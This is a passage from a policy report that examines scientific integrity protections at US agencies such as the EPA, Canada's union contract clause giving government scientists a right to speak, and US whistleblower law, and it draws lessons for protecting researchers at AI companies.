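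Section 5 returned agencies to the integrity policies in force on 19 January 2021, the day before Biden took office, until they could write new ones. It also told agency heads to revoke the appointments and procedures created under Biden's memorandum. The replacement policies should encourage an open exchange of ideas and protect employees who consider alternative scientific opinions.

Section 7 transferred enforcement of the rules to a "senior appointee", meaning a presidential appointee or another senior official from outside the career service. The appointee runs the process for alleged violations, may consult scientific experts but doesn't have to, and can refer employees for discipline. Section 7 allows no other process unless a law requires one, so a scientist who accuses a political appointee of burying a report must take the complaint to another political appointee.

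Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP, defended this arrangement as democratic, arguing that people appointed to represent the public should help direct research that taxpayers fund (quoted in Daniel, 2025, *‘Gold Standard Science’ Plans Emphasize Existing Agency Efforts*). This is a good argument for letting appointees choose which research to fund and what to do about the results, but a much weaker one for letting them judge whether a colleague altered a finding, since voters need accurate findings to judge the government.

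The order creates no right that a scientist could enforce in court. Biden's OSTP had put almost the same disclaimer in its own policy two years earlier, so scientists had no legal right under that policy for the new administration to take away.

The practical effects were uneven at first. *OSTP Issues Agency Guidance for Gold Standard Science* (2025), from the White House OSTP, gave agencies 60 days to report on their efforts, and Daniel found that their plans mostly continued existing work. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds and conducts medical research, was even considering giving its scientists more freedom by having reviewers check papers only for compliance with policy and regulations, instead of approving their scientific content. But in June, 484 NIH employees had signed a letter in which they accused the administration of applying academic freedom selectively and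 called the interruption of grants on subjects such as COVID-19 censorship.

### How long the stronger policies lasted

The NIH lost its scientific integrity policy before the order. The policy took effect at the end of 2024, and the administration withdrew it on 28 March 2025, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *Trump Administration Withdraws NIH Scientific Integrity Policy*. Scientific American's *Trump Administration Cancels NIH Scientific Integrity Policy* reports that the NIH cited the policy's language about diversity and inclusion as the reason for the withdrawal. The policy had combined protection from interference with this more contested commitment, which gave the new administration a reason to withdraw both.

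The EPA published its new scientific integrity policy on 16 January 2025, four days before Trump's inauguration. By 21 August the agency had removed it and gone back to the 2012 version, citing the May order (Bravender and Reilly, 2025, *EPA deletes Biden-era scientific integrity policy*). Two weeks later the Department of the Interior announced the return of a 2018 policy (*Interior Department Restores Gold Standard Science Across Federal Decision-Making*, 2025).

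Several agencies lost their integrity officials. In *A Not So Happy Anniversary*, written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, Barbati-Dajches (2026) compared agencies' current integrity policies with archived copies. The policies at NOAA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology had become vague about who enforces the rules, and the National Science Foundation's policy named nobody. None of the three explained what happens after someone reports a violation. The Department of Transportation, the FDA and the NIH had removed their policies from their previous web pages, so outsiders could not tell which rules applied at those agencies.

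Until the summer of 2026, the administration had mostly replaced newer policies with older ones. On 19 August the Department of Commerce, which includes NOAA and the Census Bureau, went further and deleted its ban on political interference. Its January 2025 policy had promised that findings would not be "suppressed, delayed, or altered for political purposes". NPR's *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report* (2026) found that this promise and the provision for independent review were gone. The department did not announce the change or respond to NPR's questions.

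The revision came a day after the Census Bureau published an unusual report on voting by non-citizens. The team behind the report had ties to a think tank founded by officials from Trump's first administration. NPR does not show that the report caused the revision. Still, a Census Bureau statistician who objected to such a report could have cited the department's ban in July but not by the end of August.

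McKenzie (2026) reports in *Science Agencies Pull ‘Political Interference’ Protections From Scientific Integrity Policies* that the National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's university research, dropped similar language. The American Political Science Association objected in October in its *Statement on the Removal of Language Prohibiting Political Interference in NSF Grants* (2026).

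The policies adopted around 2012 lasted much longer than those of 2023 to 2025, and the EPA's earlier policy is back in force. But although they stayed in place throughout Trump's first term, EPA scientists still reported fear and political pressure in 2018. How long a policy lasts is poor evidence that it works, because an administration has little reason to repeal a rule that doesn't constrain it.

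Rules from outside an agency are harder for it to remove. Statistical agencies such as the Census Bureau must also follow a federal regulation, based on a 2018 law, that requires their data to be impartial and free from undue influence. The Department of Commerce can't delete that regulation by editing its own policy. Still, Nancy Potok, a former deputy director of the bureau, told NPR that the revision "eliminates the guardrails" against interference, which suggests she doesn't expect the regulation to be enough.

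### What scientists have reported since

No survey can yet show how the removals affected federal scientists. The Union of Concerned Scientists lists no surveys after 2022, and other groups' surveys have reached few government employees. The American Society of Naturalists' *2026 July Survey* (2026) analysed 977 responses after scientific societies emailed more than 36,000 members in ecology, evolution and marine science that June. Of the respondents, 51% reported a chilling effect on free speech, but only about 60 (6%) worked for the federal government or had recently left it. The rest were mostly academics and others whom agency integrity policies don't cover.

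Inside Climate News' *Fearing Retaliation, Scientists Are Struggling to Share Impacts of Federal Cuts* reports that at least two agencies put staff on leave in the summer of 2025 after they criticised cuts to research, and that some later lost their jobs. Many others would speak only anonymously. The staff put on leave had criticised government policy in public, which is different from reporting a suppressed study to an integrity official, but their treatment could easily deter a scientist from making such a report.

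Congress could make the protections harder to remove by passing the Scientific Integrity Act, which would require agencies to adopt and enforce policies against suppressing research. More than 100 members sponsored the bill when it was introduced in the House in February 2025, according to the Congressional Record (2025). Brian Schatz, who had led the senators questioning OpenAI about its exit agreements, introduced the bill in the Senate in 2026. If it doesn't pass before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

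## The US Environmental Protection Agency and its complaint system

The surveys of federal scientists recorded what respondents thought of integrity policies, but not how often anyone used them. The EPA has published both complaint counts and staff surveys, so outsiders can see how its 2012 policy worked in practice.

The policy covered all staff, including political appointees. It barred managers from pressuring scientists to change their findings, and barred everyone from suppressing findings or delaying their release. Scientists could review, correct and approve the scientific content of any public document that relied heavily on their research. Employees had to report breaches.

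*Further Efforts Needed to Uphold Scientific Integrity Policy at EPA* (2020), an audit by the agency's independent Office of Inspector General, reports that few people ran this system. A scientific integrity official led it from the agency's research office, with a deputy in each region and each of the other major offices. From 2015 to 2019, the official had only one or two full-time colleagues, although internal plans called for a staff of five. The deputies all had other duties, and some were junior employees who would have struggled to correct a senior official.

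### The path of a complaint

If a manager deletes a cancer warning from an EPA toxicologist's draft without a scientific reason, the toxicologist can ask the integrity official or a deputy for advice, anonymously if they prefer. If that doesn't solve the problem, or the matter is urgent, they can make a formal allegation, ideally with evidence, a timeline and the names of witnesses. The integrity office then gathers information and decides whether the manager broke the policy.

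The integrity office can recommend restoring the warning, but it can't discipline the manager. EPA's *2020 Annual Report on Scientific Integrity* explains that the office's recommendations aim at "safeguarding the science" and that discipline is up to the manager's superiors. If the manager retaliates, the toxicologist has to report it to the inspector general. According to EPA, federal law protects EPA staff who disclose censorship of research only if they reasonably believe that the censorship involves or would cause, for example, a breach of the law, an abuse of authority or a serious danger to public health.

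The informal route sometimes worked quickly. One employee complained that managers were delaying a report several years in development. The integrity official talked to the manager, and the agency released the report within a week. The inspector general still criticised the published account of the case for omitting whether anyone had broken the policy and what would prevent another delay.

Another complaint led to a public admission. In October 2017 the EPA's press office cancelled talks by three scientists at a workshop on Narragansett Bay, including a panel discussion of climate change. Five employees complained to the integrity official, and members of Congress wrote to the agency's head. That December he accepted that the complaint was justified, and the agency set up procedures to prevent a repeat. But the integrity office left this case out when it reported other upheld complaints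 at its next annual staff meeting, which gave employees who hadn't heard the outcome less reason to make complaints of their own.

The system was weakest when a complaint concerned the agency's leaders. The written policy covered political appointees, but the people who had to apply it worked for them. In one case involving senior officials or political appointees, the integrity office had still not convened a review panel by November 2019 because members of its committee were reluctant to get involved.

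### Formal complaints and requests for advice

The EPA's fiscal year runs from October to September. EPA's *2021 Scientific Integrity Annual Report* (2024) and the report for the previous year give these figures:

| Period | Requests for advice | Formal allegations |
|---|---|---|
| February 2012 to September 2019 | 179 | 84 |
| Fiscal year 2020 | 56 | 17 |
| Fiscal year 2021 | 93 | 8 |
| Total | 328 | 109 |

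The integrity office drafted separate procedures for advice and allegations in fiscal year 2018, then relabelled many old allegations as requests for advice. The early figures therefore do not show what people originally filed.

Formal allegations fell by more than half in 2021, but requests for advice rose by two-thirds, so the fall doesn't mean that interference declined. The agency's 2021 report suggests that more staff may have sought advice because they had become more comfortable approaching the integrity official. According to the 2020 report, however, many people who asked for advice that year said they would have made a formal allegation if they hadn't feared retaliation. The change of administration in January 2021 may also have encouraged people to come forward, since the agency's new head promised to investigate political interference under his predecessors.

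By March 2020 the integrity office had received 85 allegations. It had upheld 20 and rejected 25, and was still investigating 12. Complainants had withdrawn another 12, while 10 were not about scientific integrity and 6 had gone to the inspector general. The office had upheld 44% of the 45 allegations it decided on their merits.

The complaint system was slow, however. In fiscal years 2020 and 2021, the EPA received 25 allegations and closed six. Three of the six were disputes over authorship or posting a manuscript without a co-author's consent. The EPA closed one about peer review because of a lawsuit, and one about interference because the complainant had supplied too little information. In the sixth case, it agreed that managers had not properly considered two scientists' dissenting opinion, and the managers promised to follow the correct process. None of the six ended in a decision that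 a manager had altered or suppressed a finding, although interference was one of the most common subjects of complaint.

Outsiders have had trouble checking the results. The integrity office told the inspector general that it had upheld 22 complaints. But when Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER), a nonprofit that represents agency staff in disputes, requested the records in March 2022, the EPA could at first produce only one. The inspector general also had trouble getting information. According to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2024), from late 2022 the inspector general had to send the integrity office a formal request every month to make sure of learning about new concerns.

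### What staff told the inspector general in 2018

In November and December 2018, the EPA Office of Inspector General sent a survey to 18,377 employees and contractors, and 4,320 (23.5%) replied. Of the 4,265 who answered a question about the policy, 3,987 (93%) at least knew it existed. Of the 1,842 who gave an opinion on how the agency implemented it, 1,025 (56%) were satisfied. Another 2,094 said they had no basis for an opinion.

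The survey put more detailed questions to people whose work involved science. Of these, 394 (14%) had not reported a possible violation, though they had a duty to. When asked what kind of problem it was, with more than one answer allowed, 251 chose interference by a manager or senior leader, and 175 chose the suppression or delay of a report.

The inspector general asked these people to explain in their own words why they had stayed silent, and published only the common themes. Respondents feared retaliation, thought reporting would make no difference, believed the agency's leaders were themselves interfering, or felt that politics mattered more than science.

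A separate question gives numbers for a larger group, the 1,161 people who felt uncomfortable about reporting and gave their reasons:

| Reason for discomfort | Share |
|---|---|
| Doubt that the agency would protect their confidentiality | 68% |
| Fear of retaliation by senior leaders | 62% |
| Doubt that anyone would resolve the problem | 58% |
| Doubt that the agency would handle the complaint fairly | 50% |
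| Not wanting to look like a troublemaker | 47% |
| Not understanding how to report | 41% |
| Fear of retaliation by their supervisor | 17% |

More than three times as many people feared senior leaders as feared their own supervisor. Better training could help those who didn't understand the process, but it would do little to reduce the fear of senior leaders.

The inspector general also compared the results with the EPA's survey from the winter of 2015–16. The share of scientific staff who knew how to report a problem rose from 41% to 50%, while the share who felt able to express scientific opinions without fear of retaliation fell from 72% to 57%. The response rate fell from 39% to 23.5%, so different kinds of people may have answered. Still, the results match the pattern at the Fish and Wildlife Service, where staff also knew the rules better but felt less safe.

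### How many people reported?

The counts of 394 silent respondents and 85 formal allegations don't show what share of problems staff reported, because the survey counted people and the integrity office counted cases. Dozens of the 394 could have seen the same incident, just as five employees complained about the cancelled talks at Narragansett Bay. Some of the 85 allegations came from outside the agency. The survey also missed more than three-quarters of the staff, who may have kept quiet about other problems.

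The allegations also leave out concerns that staff report to a supervisor, unless the staff member or the supervisor passes them on to the integrity office. In the survey, 78% of scientific staff said they would be likely to take a concern to their direct supervisor, and only 34% to the integrity official.

The survey alone allows a rougher but fairer estimate. At some point in their careers, 207 of the scientific staff who responded had reported a possible violation to someone. If none of them was also among the 394, 601 people had seen a problem and 34% of them had reported one. If all 207 had also kept another problem to themselves, only 394 people had seen one, and 53% had reported at least once. So between about a third and a half of the respondents who had seen a problem had reported one. Even this range is generous, because someone who reported one problem and kept quiet about five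 others counts as having reported.

Of the 207 who did report, 133 thought nobody had dealt with the matter promptly, and 144 thought the outcome was not objective. Many had gone to a supervisor, so these answers do not show how well the integrity office handled complaints.

### The agency's own survey in 2021

In May 2021 the EPA surveyed all 14,734 of its federal employees about their experiences in 2019 and 2020, the last two years of Donald Trump's first term. Of these, 2,668 (18.1%) completed the survey. Joe Biden was president by then, so respondents may have felt freer to criticise the agency's former leaders, or may have remembered those years as worse than they were.

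The best-known figures come from PEER's *EPA Scientific Integrity Survey Highlights* (2021), a two-page summary that gives percentages but mostly leaves out how many people answered. The full tables from EPA show that the percentages are accurate. They also show that people had a much better opinion of their own office or region than of the agency as a whole, which PEER's summary doesn't mention:

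| Statement | Disagreed, about the whole EPA | Disagreed, about their own office or region |
|---|---|---|
| I could openly express my scientific opinions without fear of retaliation | 48.7% (1,014 of 2,082) | 28.0% (621 of 2,214) |
| My findings, products or conclusions were not altered or suppressed | 36.1% (674 of 1,867) | 23.6% (479 of 2,033) |
| Scientists were protected from intimidation or coercion to alter findings | 56.0% (1,269 of 2,265) | 31.1% (726 of 2,335) |

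In the 2021 survey, 48.7% feared retaliation, compared with 26% who gave the equivalent answer in 2018. Part of the gap arose because only the 2018 survey offered a neutral option. But even if everyone who chose that option had been counted as fearing retaliation, the 2018 figure would have been only 43%. Fear may have grown, although the two surveys covered different periods and the 2018 question went only to people involved in science.

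The 36.1% figure needs more caution because it counts people who disagreed that their work was *not* altered or suppressed, a double negative that is easy to misread. When asked more directly whether anyone had pressured them to misrepresent or improperly alter conclusions in a scientific product during those two years, only 137 people said yes, or 8% of those to whom the question applied. For policy documents, it was 182 people, or 11%. PEER rounded these figures up to "nearly one in ten" and "approximately one in eight". A manager can alter a report without pressuring its author, so the true extent of interference could be well above 8%, but the survey can't show how far.

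PEER reports the answers to another question misleadingly. It says that 65.3% of respondents were less satisfied with the culture of scientific integrity after a reorganisation or felt the same as before. The question went only to the EPA's chemical safety office, where 242 people answered. Most of that 65.3% reported no change. Only 12.4% of respondents were less satisfied, while 19.8% were more satisfied.

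About half of the people who had reported an allegation and contacted the integrity office about it found the office helpful (26 of 51, or 51%), according to EPA's *Reporting & Addressing Lapses in Scientific Integrity Questions (30-46)* (2023). The share was 56% for the inspector general (19 of 34), 59% for unions (16 of 27) and 42% for direct supervisors (33 of 79). These groups are so small that chance could easily explain the differences. Some people may also have rated an office as unhelpful because it fairly rejected their complaint.

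Of the survey's 2,668 respondents, 436 (16%) had an allegation from 2019 or 2020 that they hadn't reported. Among them, 242 mentioned interference by a manager or other decision-maker, and 187 mentioned suppression or delay. The integrity office received 28 formal allegations in fiscal years 2019 and 2020, which cover nearly the same period. The 436 and the 28 can't be combined into a reporting rate, for the same reasons as before, but the formal complaints clearly reflect only a small part of what staff believed they had seen.

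In all, 209 people (8%) said they had at some time suffered retaliation over a scientific integrity issue. Only 161 people answered the question about whom they had contacted with an allegation, so at least some of the retaliation must have followed something other than a report, such as an argument with a manager about a result. A policy that protects only people who file complaints would miss these cases.

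### The chemical reviewers

The best-documented complaint of interference and retaliation at the EPA came from scientists who assess new chemicals. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *EPA's Scientific Integrity Program Lacks Teeth, Group Alleges* reports that four of them came forward with internal emails in 2021. They said managers had tampered with their risk assessments to make chemicals look safer. Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER), which represented them, argued that the agency had ignored nearly all the integrity complaints it had received in recent years.

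If the reviewers were right, this was interference under the EPA's own definition. The agency's examples of interference include removing hazards from an assessment and letting decisions about how to manage a risk influence the estimate of its size. Managers can reasonably disagree with a reviewer about how cautious to be, and the agency had written guidance on resolving such disagreements, but only 27% of respondents to the 2021 survey had known about it.

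Five scientists eventually complained to the inspector general's hotline. In September 2024 the EPA Office of Inspector General published five reports on their allegations of retaliation. According to *Watchdog slams EPA for retaliation on chemical reviews* (Borst, 2024), the office found that senior managers had reassigned whistleblowers, passed them over for promotion and harassed them, complaining that they were "too 'conservative'" in judging whether a new chemical was dangerous.

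The reports dealt only with retaliation. Truthout's *EPA Scientists Pressured to Downplay Harms From Chemicals During Trump Admin*, a republished ProPublica article, explains that the inspector general left the scientific allegations for later reports. Three years after coming forward, the reviewers had official support for their claim that managers had punished them, but no ruling on whether those managers had wrongly changed the assessments, which was the more important question for people exposed to the chemicals.

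The head of the chemical safety office responded by promising all its managers refresher training on scientific integrity and whistleblower law, and said the office was considering whether to do more. The EPA noted that the events had begun under the previous administration. Training seems a weak response to managers who had damaged people's careers, since ignorance of the rules was probably not their main problem. The case shows the value of an investigator outside the chain of command. The inspector general was willing to find against senior managers, whereas the integrity office's committee had hesitated to convene a panel on a case involving senior officials.

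Another dispute over a chemical shows why the inspector general wanted a stronger policy. Shortly before Trump left office in 2021, his appointees overrode staff scientists to weaken the toxicity assessment of PFBS, one of the long-lasting industrial chemicals known as PFAS. The Biden administration reversed the change. In 2023 the inspector general warned that the agency had no safeguards against a repeat. PEER reports that the EPA at first rejected all the inspector general's recommendations, then promised to address them in its new integrity policy. In June 2024 the inspector general complained that the draft policy did not solve the problem. The agency dropped the finished policy in August 2025.

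### The dissent letter of 2025

In June 2025 nearly 300 EPA employees signed a "Declaration of Dissent" addressed to Lee Zeldin, the agency's head, accusing the Trump administration of "recklessly undermining" the EPA's mission. The integrity policy did not clearly protect the signers because their criticism was public.

Some employees checked beforehand whether they could sign. The agency's ethics officials saw no problem if staff signed in a personal capacity and in their own time, according to internal emails that PEER describes. E&E News' *Trump EPA punished dissenters despite ‘legal risk’ warning* quotes a 2 July warning from an EPA employment lawyer that the agency "would be prohibited from retaliating" against the signers. He relied on *Pickering v. Board of Education*, a Supreme Court case that protects government employees who speak as private citizens on matters of public concern,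 unless the speech interferes too much with their work.

The next day the EPA put about 140 signers on leave and began investigating them. In a 2026 letter published by Senator Van Hollen's office, senators wrote that the agency kept the signers on leave for 80 days or more, then fired 20 and suspended the rest. Government Executive's *EPA workers fired over dissent letter appeal to MSPB* (2025) put the number of dismissals at about 15 and reported the explanation that they had worked in "public-facing" roles. Seven of those fired were still in their probationary year. They allege that the EPA chose them because they had fewer job protections, not because they had done anything worse than their colleagues.

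Other agencies treated the signers of similar letters differently. According to PEER, which represents some of the fired staff, signers at NASA and the National Science Foundation faced no discipline. The Federal Emergency Management Agency put more than a dozen signers on leave for eight months and then reinstated them. All these employees could invoke the same constitutional right to free speech, so the different outcomes suggest that the choices of each agency's leaders mattered more, at least in the short term, than the rights employees had on paper.

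The EPA's signers have used several routes to challenge their punishment:

- In December 2025 six fired employees appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, a federal tribunal for government staff. Bloomberg Government's *Fired EPA Employees File First Amendment Challenges at MSPB* (2025) reports that they alleged breaches of their right to free speech and retaliation for their perceived political affiliation.
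- In April 2026 fifteen suspended employees complained to the Office of Special Counsel, an agency that investigates the mistreatment of federal workers, according to Mehta (2026), in *EPA Staff Challenge Suspensions Over Critical Open Letter*.
- In July 2026 the seven probationary employees sued for reinstatement, as Wagner (2026), in *Fired EPA dissenters sue for reinstatement, alleging First Amendment violations*, reports. The Daily Signal's *Deep State Strikes, as EPA Employees Who Signed Anti-Trump Letter Sue* adds that three filed in Washington, D.C., and four in Illinois.

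News reports up to July 2026 mention no ruling in any of these cases. The judges will probably have to weigh the signers' right to speak against any disruption the letter caused, and the EPA's own legal advice should help the signers. Even if they win, they will have spent a year or more without their jobs, and colleagues deciding whether to speak have already seen this happen.

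## Canada's scientific integrity clause in union contracts

The union contracts of Canada's government scientists give them a right to speak about their research, and a labour board outside their departments can enforce it. Staff at the EPA relied instead on an integrity policy that their employer wrote, applied and could withdraw. The Canadian scientists' union, the Professional Institute of the Public Service of Canada (PIPSC), surveyed them in 2013, four years before the first of these contracts, and three more times between 2017 and 2024. A change of government in 2015 makes it harder to tell what the contracts achieved.

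### The surveys of 2013 and 2017

In November 2007 Environment Canada, the federal environment department, began routing all media interviews with its scientists through communications staff. Several other departments copied the rule under Stephen Harper's Conservative government. PIPSC's *The Big Chill* (2013) reports that under these rules Kristi Miller, a government fisheries scientist, could not publicly discuss salmon research she had published in *Science*, and that media officers shadowed scientists at a polar conference in Montreal.

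The union hired a polling firm, Environics Research, to find out how common such treatment was. In June 2013 the firm invited 15,398 scientists to take part, and 4,069 (26%) did. It repeated most of the questions between 29 May and 27 June 2017, when 3,025 of 16,377 (18.5%) replied. PIPSC's *Defrosting Public Science* compares the answers:

| Share of respondents who said that | 2013 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
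| they could not speak freely to the media about their work | 90% | 53% |
| they could not publicly share concerns about a harmful departmental decision without fear of censure or retaliation | 86% | 73% |
| managers or press staff had stopped them answering a question from the public or media | 37% (past five years) | 20% (since 2015) |
| they knew of cases in which their department had withheld information and left a misleading impression | 48% (no time limit) | 29% (since 2015) |

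The figures on blocked answers and withheld information probably exaggerate the improvement, because in 2017 the scientists were describing less than two years. The 90% figure should also be read with caution, because the 2013 statement was about speaking "freely and without constraints", and a scientist who only had to notify the press office could truthfully disagree with it. Most respondents (61%) thought the government should restrict the sharing of findings in some cases, such as for national security.

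A union knows who its members are, so these invitations probably reached the right people more reliably than those for some US surveys. But most members didn't reply, so the union's quoted margins of error (under two percentage points) are probably too small. The union was also campaigning on the issue.

### What a scientist may say and publish

The union began to seek contractual protection while Harper was in office. Canadian Manufacturing's *Union to take muzzled science issue to bargaining table with feds* quotes the union's president, Debi Daviau, who said bargaining seemed to be "the only way to get this government's attention". A sceptic told Canadian Labour Reporter (2015) that the union might have to give something up in return. The Liberals won the election in October 2015, but the union still wanted the right to speak in a contract because "governments and government policies come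 and go", as Daviau put it in PIPSC's *Federal Scientists Successfully Negotiate Right to Speak within Union Contracts* (2016). The union reached its first agreements with the Liberal government in December 2016.

A one-sentence clause in Treasury Board's *Research (RE)* (2024), the current contract for federal researchers, gives employees "the right to express themselves on science and their research" even if they are not official spokespeople. They must respect the public service's code of values and ethics. A government chemist can therefore answer a journalist's questions about a published study without waiting for the press office to choose a spokesperson.

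The contract protects publication less well. The employer may suggest revisions to a paper or refuse to approve it, but it may not refuse unreasonably and must give written reasons if the author asks. If managers insist on changes that the author rejects, the author can have their name removed, which protects their reputation but does not prevent the changes.

A memorandum attached to the contract goes further by requiring every department with more than ten of these researchers or scientists to adopt an integrity policy. Most departments closely followed the Office of the Chief Science Advisor's *Model Policy on Scientific Integrity*, which the government's science adviser, the union and the Treasury Board (the scientists' employer) wrote together in 2018. Under the model policy:

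- scientists can speak about their research without anyone's approval;
- they can publish without approval unless a paper explicitly discusses federal law, regulation or policy;
- nobody may suppress, alter or delay findings without "clear and compelling reasons";
- scientists must approve public communications that describe their work.

The policy defines interference broadly enough to include dissuading someone from reporting a result, so it protects scientists from more than the contract does. But it is easier to change and harder to enforce, and both the contract and the Treasury Board's mandatory directives override it. The Government of Canada's *Model Policy on Scientific Integrity (Updated February 2026)* (2026) shows how easily the details can change. It kept the right to speak without approval and now requires departments to publish their policies. But scientists must now submit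 every draft paper to a manager for review, where the earlier version said only that they "should", and intellectual property is now a listed reason for withholding research.

### From a grievance to the labour board

Suppose a department reprimands a scientist for talking to a journalist about their own research. The scientist has 25 working days to file a grievance. Because the case depends on the meaning of the contract, the union must approve the grievance and represent the scientist. The grievance then passes through up to three levels of management, the last being the department head or their representative. If everyone uses the full time normally allowed, this takes 60 working days, or about twelve weeks.

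If management still refuses, the case can go to adjudication. The Federal Public Sector Labour Relations and Employment Board's *Labour Relations Procedural Guide* lists individual, group and policy grievances among the matters that come before the board. In a policy grievance, the union disputes the employer's interpretation of the contract in its own name. The grievance starts at the final level of management, and no scientist has to be the complainant, which could be valuable where people are afraid to come forward. None of the AI companies' published policies has an equivalent.

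Scientists can also take a dismissal, demotion, suspension or financial penalty to adjudication. The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed had no such appeal under its policy. Subtler retaliation, such as dull assignments, can go to adjudication only if the scientist can show that it breached the contract. Otherwise, the department's leadership makes the final decision.

A complaint that a manager broke the integrity policy may meet the same obstacle. It normally goes to a "science integrity lead" appointed by the department's head. According to the Office of the Chief Science Advisor's *Achievements, challenges, and future directions* (2026), some departments have given this job to senior executives in their science branches, who may manage the people involved. The union could argue that the memorandum, as part of the contract, lets the labour board enforce the policy too, but the contract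 doesn't clearly say so.

Neither the office's 2026 review nor the union's latest report on its surveys mentions a board decision on the right to speak. Managers may be respecting the clause, or settling disputes before they reach the board. Scientists may also not be using it, and PIPSC's *A science roadmap for Canada's future* gives ignorance of the right, more than fear, as the reason. The clause is least reliable when the stakes are highest, because without a ruling a scientist can't be sure how sharply they may criticise their department before they breach the ethics code.

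### Why the clause can't explain the improvement by 2017

The new Liberal government lifted the restrictions well before the clause existed. It declared its scientists free to talk to the media on 6 November 2015 and rescinded the old communications policy in May 2016. The Treasury Board and the union signed the memoranda on scientific integrity on 15 May and 1 June 2017, and the second survey opened on 29 May. Research Money's *Federal researchers gain scientific integrity clause in new collective agreement* reports that other groups of scientists were still negotiating when the researchers got their clause.

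News of the December 2016 agreements may have encouraged some people, but almost nobody had had time to use the clause, so the fall from 90% to 53% must be mostly due to the change of government and the repeal of the old restrictions. The survey can't separate those two causes because they happened at the same time. It suggests that removing a written restriction can help, particularly when leaders clearly want it gone.

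Even so, more than half of the respondents felt unable to speak freely over 18 months after the government told them they could. Daviau said the policy had changed but "nobody seemed to know about it". One scientist described a director who seemed "to not have gotten the memo". The government replied in *Canada's Commitment to Open Science* that "culture change takes time". That is fair, but it also means an announcement from a chief executive may do little for a researcher whose manager preferred the old rules.

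The share of scientists who feared retaliation fell by 13 percentage points, much less than the 37-point fall in the share who felt gagged. One reason may be that talking to a reporter about a published study rarely threatens anyone, whereas the retaliation question was about exposing a departmental decision that could harm the public. A scientist can learn from one email that interviews are allowed, but will probably need to see colleagues criticise the department and keep their careers before feeling safe to do the same.

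### Requests to change findings, 2013 to 2024

Changes after mid-2017 are a better guide to what the contracts and policies achieved. The union's *Science roadmap* gives no 2021 or 2024 results for the questions on speaking freely and fear of retaliation. It does report that the share of scientists whose managers had asked them to alter or omit findings for non-scientific reasons fell from 22% in 2013 to 13% in 2017, and was again 13% in 2024.

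Much of the early fall comes from a change in how the union calculated the percentages. The 22% leaves out people who answered "not applicable", while the 13% for 2017 appears to include everyone. *The Big Chill* itself put managers and political staff combined at only 19%, so managers alone can't have reached 22% of the same group. Dividing the union's published counts by all respondents gives a smaller change:

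| Source of the request | 2013, as published | 2013, all respondents | 2017 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managers or supervisors | 22% | 17% | 13% | 13% |
| Political staff | 15% | 8% | 5% | 8% |
| Business or industry | 16% | 10% | 9% | 11% |

The union doesn't say how many people answered in 2024, but the counts it reports imply just under 2,000. If the 2024 percentages are also based on all respondents, requests from political staff were as common that year as under Harper. The right to speak to journalists was never likely to stop such requests. But the integrity policies ban acting on them without good reason, and 20 departments had such a policy by 2020. As in the US surveys, there is no sign that the policies reduced interference.

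Other answers in the union's surveys changed while the clause stayed the same. The share of scientists who would definitely recommend their career to young people rose from 21% in 2017 to 38% in 2021, then fell to 26% in 2024. Funding probably explains much of this, since PIPSC also found that 52% of scientists reported cuts to their own programmes in 2024, up from 25% in 2021.

A separate survey of 741 environmental researchers, published in 2023, is weaker evidence about the clause because it also covered universities and private companies. Nearly one in ten respondents had felt political or workplace pressure to alter findings, according to CKPG Today's *Survey finds scientists feel interference in research has lessened but still occurs* (2023). *Canadian scientists are still being muzzled and that risks undermining climate policy*, an article in The Conversation by the researchers who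 ran the survey, reports that scientists' ability to communicate was improving but that 92% had experienced some interference. That figure covers everything from funding limits to pressure to change results, so it does not measure censorship.

The government could have settled much of this itself. All 25 departments that need an integrity policy now have one, and the Office of the Chief Science Advisor has written a model staff survey for them. But by 2025 only one department reported having surveyed its staff, and 21 had no plan in force for checking whether their policy worked. The union says that most complaints go through informal personnel channels, and that some investigators needed basic peer review explained to them.

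The contracts have lasted longer than several of the stronger US policies. But the Liberals won the elections of 2019, 2021 and 2025, so no government that wanted to silence its scientists has tested the clause. Such a government could try to remove it in negotiations when a contract came up for renewal.

### What a similar term would need at an AI company

None of the Canadian documents discusses AI companies, so any lessons for them have to be inferred from how the clause works. A similar term at an AI company would have to cover findings as well as speech, because researchers gain little from being free to discuss safety in general if they can't release their results. The term could let the company withhold a paper only for listed reasons, such as to protect trade secrets or to avoid helping someone make weapons, and require it to give those reasons in writing. A general duty of loyalty,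 like the one in Canada's ethics code, would leave staff guessing what they could say.

The union is the hardest part of the Canadian arrangement to copy. It represents the scientist and can bring a policy grievance, so nobody has to complain personally. A researcher at an AI company without a union would need the employer to pay for a lawyer and for an arbitrator chosen by both sides. The contract could also give a named outside organisation the right to bring a case on behalf of staff. Arbitration alone does not guarantee protection, since Meta used it to stop a former director from promoting a critical book. DeepMind's British staff, who asked Google in May 2026 to recognise a union, are the most likely to get something closer to the Canadian arrangement.

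Most American AI researchers work at will, so the contract term would also have to limit dismissal. The company would need to give written reasons for firing a researcher, and the arbitrator would need the power to reinstate the researcher as well as award money.

The process would have to be much faster than Canada's, which involves twelve weeks of internal steps and then a wait for a hearing. A company could release a model in that time. An arbitrator who had signed a confidentiality agreement could hear an urgent dispute over a safety finding within days, before the launch. Companies would object that this gives an outsider influence over their release dates. They could let the arbitrator decide only whether the finding reaches the board or a regulator, and keep the launch decision themselves.

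## Surveys of whistleblowing in the US and Australian public services

Some surveys ask public employees of every kind whether they saw wrongdoing, whom they told and what happened to them afterwards. These surveys come closest to measuring how often people who see wrongdoing report it. The largest cover US federal staff, whom the law has protected from reprisal since 1978, and Australian public servants. One Australian study also surveyed company employees.

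### How the Whistleblower Protection Act works

The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 strengthened the 1978 protections. It covers federal employees who disclose what they reasonably believe to be lawbreaking, serious mismanagement or waste of money, misuse of official power, or a substantial and specific danger to the public.

Suppose a federal meat inspector loses a promotion after reporting contamination. The inspector can complain to the Office of Special Counsel, which can investigate and press the employer to reverse the decision. If the office closes the case, or 120 days pass without a result, the inspector can appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB), the tribunal for government staff. An administrative judge at the board hears the evidence. The board's members can review the judge's decision, and a federal appeals court can review the board's decision.

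The inspector has to show that the report contributed to the decision, and can do so by proving that the manager knew about the report and acted soon afterwards. The agency must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have refused the promotion anyway. California's SB 53 divides the burden of proof in much the same way.

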